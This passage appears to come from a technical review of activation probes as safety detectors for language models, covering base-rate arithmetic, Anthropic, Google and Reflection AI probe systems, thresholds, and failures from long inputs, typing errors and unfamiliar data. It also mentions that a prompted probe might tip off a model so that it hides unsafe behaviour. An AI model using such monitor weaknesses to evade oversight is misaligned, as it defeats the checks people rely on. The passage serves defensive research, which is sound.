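The direction from "No" to "Yes" supports this objection. After one question it indicates whether a program is insecure, and after another it could indicate whether the program contains a loop. It represents the answer to whichever question was asked. A trained probe could rely on the same signal. To test this, researchers could keep the probe fixed and ask about loops instead. If the probe then flagged programs with loops, it would be measuring "yes" rather than insecurity. They could also swap the meanings of "Yes" and "No" in half of the prompts, so that neither word always went with insecure code.

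Existing results suggest that prompted probes measure more than the model's answer. David and Fomin's labels, A and B, didn't indicate what the model should judge, yet the probes still ranked malicious inputs well. Tillman and Mossing compared their probes with the model's own preference for "Yes" over "No". With enough training data, the probes were more accurate, especially at detecting incorrect factual answers. A classifier that combined the probe's score with the model's preference didn't improve on the better of the two. The comparison may underestimate the model, because Tillman and Mossing made little effort to improve the questions and didn't let the model reason before answering.

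The objection applies differently to a polynomial readout or to CARE with known environments, because the readout itself may combine the context with the content. If such a readout succeeds, the activations contain useful information about the code, but the model may not have computed that the code is dangerous in that context.

For a detector, it may not matter whether the model or the readout makes the judgement, as long as the result is accurate. But a prompted probe can inherit the model's mistakes. Tillman and Mossing also warn that the instruction, which an ordinary probe doesn't add, could alert a model that it is monitoring its own output and lead it to hide unsafe behaviour.

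A follow-up question can also change what the readout measures, because it lets the model draw conclusions that it hadn't drawn while acting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prefer descriptions to questions when they want to know whether a model suspected a test at the time. In a code review, those new conclusions are useful because the aim is to find insecure code, whether or not the model had already detected it.

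## Using directions as general safety detectors

A general safety detector would have to use one readout and one threshold to catch requests for help with fraud and weapons while allowing questions from fraud investigators and chemistry students. The same readout and threshold would also have to work equally well in a public chatbot and a company's coding tool. The detectors that developers have described in detail are much narrower. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI have each published one that covers a single area of misuse, and none of the three blocks users based only on the score of a single direction.

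### The case for a general detector

Directions are attractive as safety detectors mainly because checking them takes little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which probing every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Probes can also be fairly accurate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

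Because a linear detector needs little compute, it can score every token while the model writes, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Calling a second language model for every token would add a lot of compute and delay.

Probes are also good at ranking broad risk, as Schwarz's results on AdvBench and XSTest showed. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a probe could recognise inputs about high-stakes situations. The probe's AUROC was 0.945, barely above the 0.940 of a classifier that used only the words. But with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe caught 50% of the high-stakes inputs, compared with 38% for the word classifier. Combining the two caught 64%, and all three methods flagged at most 1% of the other inputs. A broad score like this can help decide which inputs to examine more closely.

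### When harm is rare

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is harmful, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and its false-block rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are correct is

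$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the alarms to be correct, $f$ would have to be about $\pi r$, which is 0.009% here. A high AUROC does not rule out this problem, since the detector in the example has an AUROC of about 0.997 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes.

Blocking every flagged session would stop 90 harmful sessions and interrupt 5,000 harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful session is at least 56 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one. A developer might accept that trade to prevent help with biological weapons, but probably not to prevent minor misuse. The users interrupted by mistake would mostly be people who work on dangerous subjects, because detectors often block legitimate requests on the same topic as harmful ones.

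The developer could instead refer flagged sessions to a second check. If that check clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the harmful sessions it receives, 81 correct alarms and 50 false ones remain, so about 62% of the remaining alarms are correct. But the system catches only 81% of the harmful sessions, because the first check misses some and the second wrongly clears others.

For this reason, the first threshold should be low. A first stage that catches 99% of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones sends about 50,000 harmless sessions to the next stage. A language model can check that many, but people can't, since even the original 5,090 alarms would take a reviewer 424 hours at five minutes each.

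The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If technical terms in a legitimate malware analysis mislead both checks, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. When the deciding context is missing from the text, a second model that reads the same text has the same limit as the probe. A human reviewer can get new information, for example by asking the user for proof of authorisation or looking at the account's other activity.

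OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the case, automated investigations and finally a human response. The drawback of referral is delay, because if the harm lies in the answer itself, the system has to withhold the answer until the check is finished.

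### Anthropic's linear first stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic developed a system that works on the same principle and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token, and a running average of its scores prevents one unusual token from raising an alarm. When the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

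Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system's refusal rate was 0.05%. Refusing every query the probe flagged would have meant about 110 times as many refusals. The system used about one fortieth as much compute as the team's earlier method, which ran a language model classifier on every exchange.

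The 0.05% includes any refusals that were correct, so the false-block rate could be lower. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. A similar probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku classifier on recorded attacks when both had the same refusal rate on ordinary chats. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block users by itself.

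Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less strongly correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that two checks make unrelated mistakes when one uses activations and the other uses text.

A probe that scores every token must start scoring an exchange before it ends, which complicates training. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question, but only one goes on to discuss building a weapon. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to $\exp(\bar z_t)$, where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score at token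 $t$. Tokens with low scores then count for little, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and raise its score only when the harmful part begins.

### Google's probes and long inputs

A detector can fail on a new kind of input even within one area of misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code. The table shows the errors of three probes, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was asked to classify the input.

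| Error | Linear probe, average over all tokens | Linear probe, highest running average | Redesigned probe | Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
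| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long inputs with an attack request missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attack conversations missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The first probe missed nearly all the attack requests in long inputs because it averaged scores across all tokens, which diluted the high scores from the request. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and every other token scores −1, the average is 4.5 in a 200-token input but about −1 in a 900,000-token input.

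Taking the highest running average avoids dilution, but it gives a long harmless input many more chances to produce a high score. The second probe caught almost every attack in long inputs but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

The redesigned probe is no longer linear. A small neural network first transforms each activation. The probe then calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and uses the highest average. This reduced misses on long inputs to 3%, and the probe flagged only 1.2% of long coding prompts. It still missed a quarter of the attack conversations, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

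A related probe that takes a weighted average over the whole input missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs after training on short ones. When Kramár and colleagues included long inputs in its training data, it missed only 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The activations therefore contained evidence of the attacks that the probe had not learned to use when trained on short inputs.

The threshold also depends on a judgement about which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false-alarm rate on harmless security requests. Those weights may suit a public chatbot, where few people ask about security. A company that sells security software would probably choose different weights, and therefore a different threshold for the same probe.

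Google's probes can also screen inputs for a language model. The probe classifies inputs with clearly high or low scores and sends the uncertain ones to the language model. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models it was compared with. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a combination that cost about one fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. These results are uncertain enough that the exact ranking of the methods could change. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

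### Labels that depend on purpose

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe comes closest to detecting a property that depends on context. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on about a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents wrote code and used tools. The probe reads one middle layer of the company's Beam model.

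The Iris probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It updates a state of 128 numbers at every token, so its score can depend on what it computed earlier in the session. A comparison probe without this memory caught 83% of harmful passages, compared with 93% for Iris, though Iris also flagged slightly more harmless passages. The two were much closer at detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 93% and 94%, so the memory mainly helps to locate the harm.

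The labels have to separate attackers from defenders who use the same techniques. In the scenarios Alfano and colleagues wrote, purely defensive work, such as developing a patch, is always harmless, and purely offensive work, such as stealing login details, is always harmful. Dual-use techniques, such as scanning a network or testing a system's defences, are harmful only when the user's purpose is malicious.

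A language model then divided each session into passages and labelled each passage by working through a fixed set of policy questions, taking into account the conversation up to that point. Two identical network scans can therefore get different labels if one follows a request to secure the user's own servers and the other follows a plan to rob a company.

These labels still cover only the purpose evident in the conversation, so they can't separate an attacker from an authorised tester whose session is identical. The labelling model also left a passage unlabelled when its uncertain answers could change the verdict. Those passages didn't count towards the training objective or the test, so the results exclude many of the most ambiguous cases. Testing the probe on matched sessions that use the same technique for different purposes would show how much it relies on purpose.

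Alfano and colleagues set two thresholds, intended to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

| Result | 5% setting | 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 65.0% |
| Sessions with harmful passages caught | 94.1% | 80.2% |
| Benign test sessions flagged | 5.44% | 0.98% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.09% |

The coding sessions come from a separate collection of 3,217 harmless sessions with real users. At the 5% setting, a million such sessions would produce about 5,600 false alarms. The stricter setting would reduce this to about 900, but the probe would then miss about a third of the harmful passages.

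On the main test, the best of three general-purpose language models used as text classifiers caught 72.7% of harmful passages at the 5% setting. Each model classified a passage in one call with no special training for the task, whereas the probe was trained on labels that took many calls to produce.

The text classifiers did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were acceptable. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless security requests, while the text classifiers caught 53–62% and flagged 0.1–0.3%. Iris had the highest AUROC, 0.962 against 0.948–0.957, but the classifiers ranked requests better at false-alarm rates below 10%, the range that matters most in practice.

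Monitoring every token with Iris reduced Beam's output in tokens per second by 0.6% when the probe had its own graphics processor and 64 people used the model at once. When the probe shared a processor with the model, the reduction was 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe works only with Beam and one fixed policy on cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues expect that biological weapons and other harms will need their own data, policies and tests.

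### Why thresholds don't carry over

Iris shows that a single threshold is difficult to use even for one model and one kind of misuse. At the 5% setting, it flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 2.5% of harmless sessions in the synthetic test data and 6.9% of those in the deployment data. For sessions from the security firm Gray Swan, the rate was 19%, give or take about nine percentage points. Some of these sources contain much more security work than others, so a single threshold flags some users much more often than others.

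False alarms also add up over repeated checks, as they would over the nine vulnerability probes. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks is about 40%. A detector that scores every token may make thousands of checks in one session. Those scores are far from independent, but the false-alarm rate for a single token is still little help in estimating the rate for a session. Alfano and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on whole sessions.

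Gao found that thresholds can also fail when the test data differ from the data used to set them. One experiment predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a prompt injection. Two monitors with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injection. The experiment had slightly fewer such cases than planned, so it is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens.

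Setting a strict threshold requires a lot of data. Suppose a developer scores $m$ independent harmless cases and places the threshold at the highest score. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above $\alpha$ is then at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 cases. A limit of 0.5% requires 598 cases, and a limit of 0.05% requires about 6,000. The guarantee applies only to a deployment that resembles those cases, so the developer would have to collect new cases for each different deployment.

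A developer could still use one broad direction across many deployments by setting a separate threshold for each and sending flagged sessions for review. The thresholds would need regular checks because scores can also drift over a long conversation, as the truth scores did when they reversed.

Ordinary typing errors can weaken a detector. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three small errors to each message, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. At a 1% false-block rate, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%. AUROC barely reflected this drop, falling only from 0.998 to 0.993.

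The errors rarely changed how the model understood the request. They rotated the activation at the misspelled token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The probe was vulnerable because it read a single token close to some of the errors.

Reading a later token or more tokens fixed most of the problem. Three probes that used all the tokens in the message lost at most half a percentage point. David and colleagues also added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and trained another probe to read the end of that text. This probe caught 98.7% of malicious prompts despite the errors. Prompted probes also read a later token, and Tillman and Mossing recommend them when there is enough computing power to process the added instruction.

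Unfamiliar data hurt the probes' performance more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested five kinds of probe on datasets left out of training, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, with no typing errors added. On the seven datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the original linear probe caught 39% of the malicious prompts while wrongly blocking 1% of the harmless ones, even with a new threshold for each dataset. The added text raised the share caught to only 47%.
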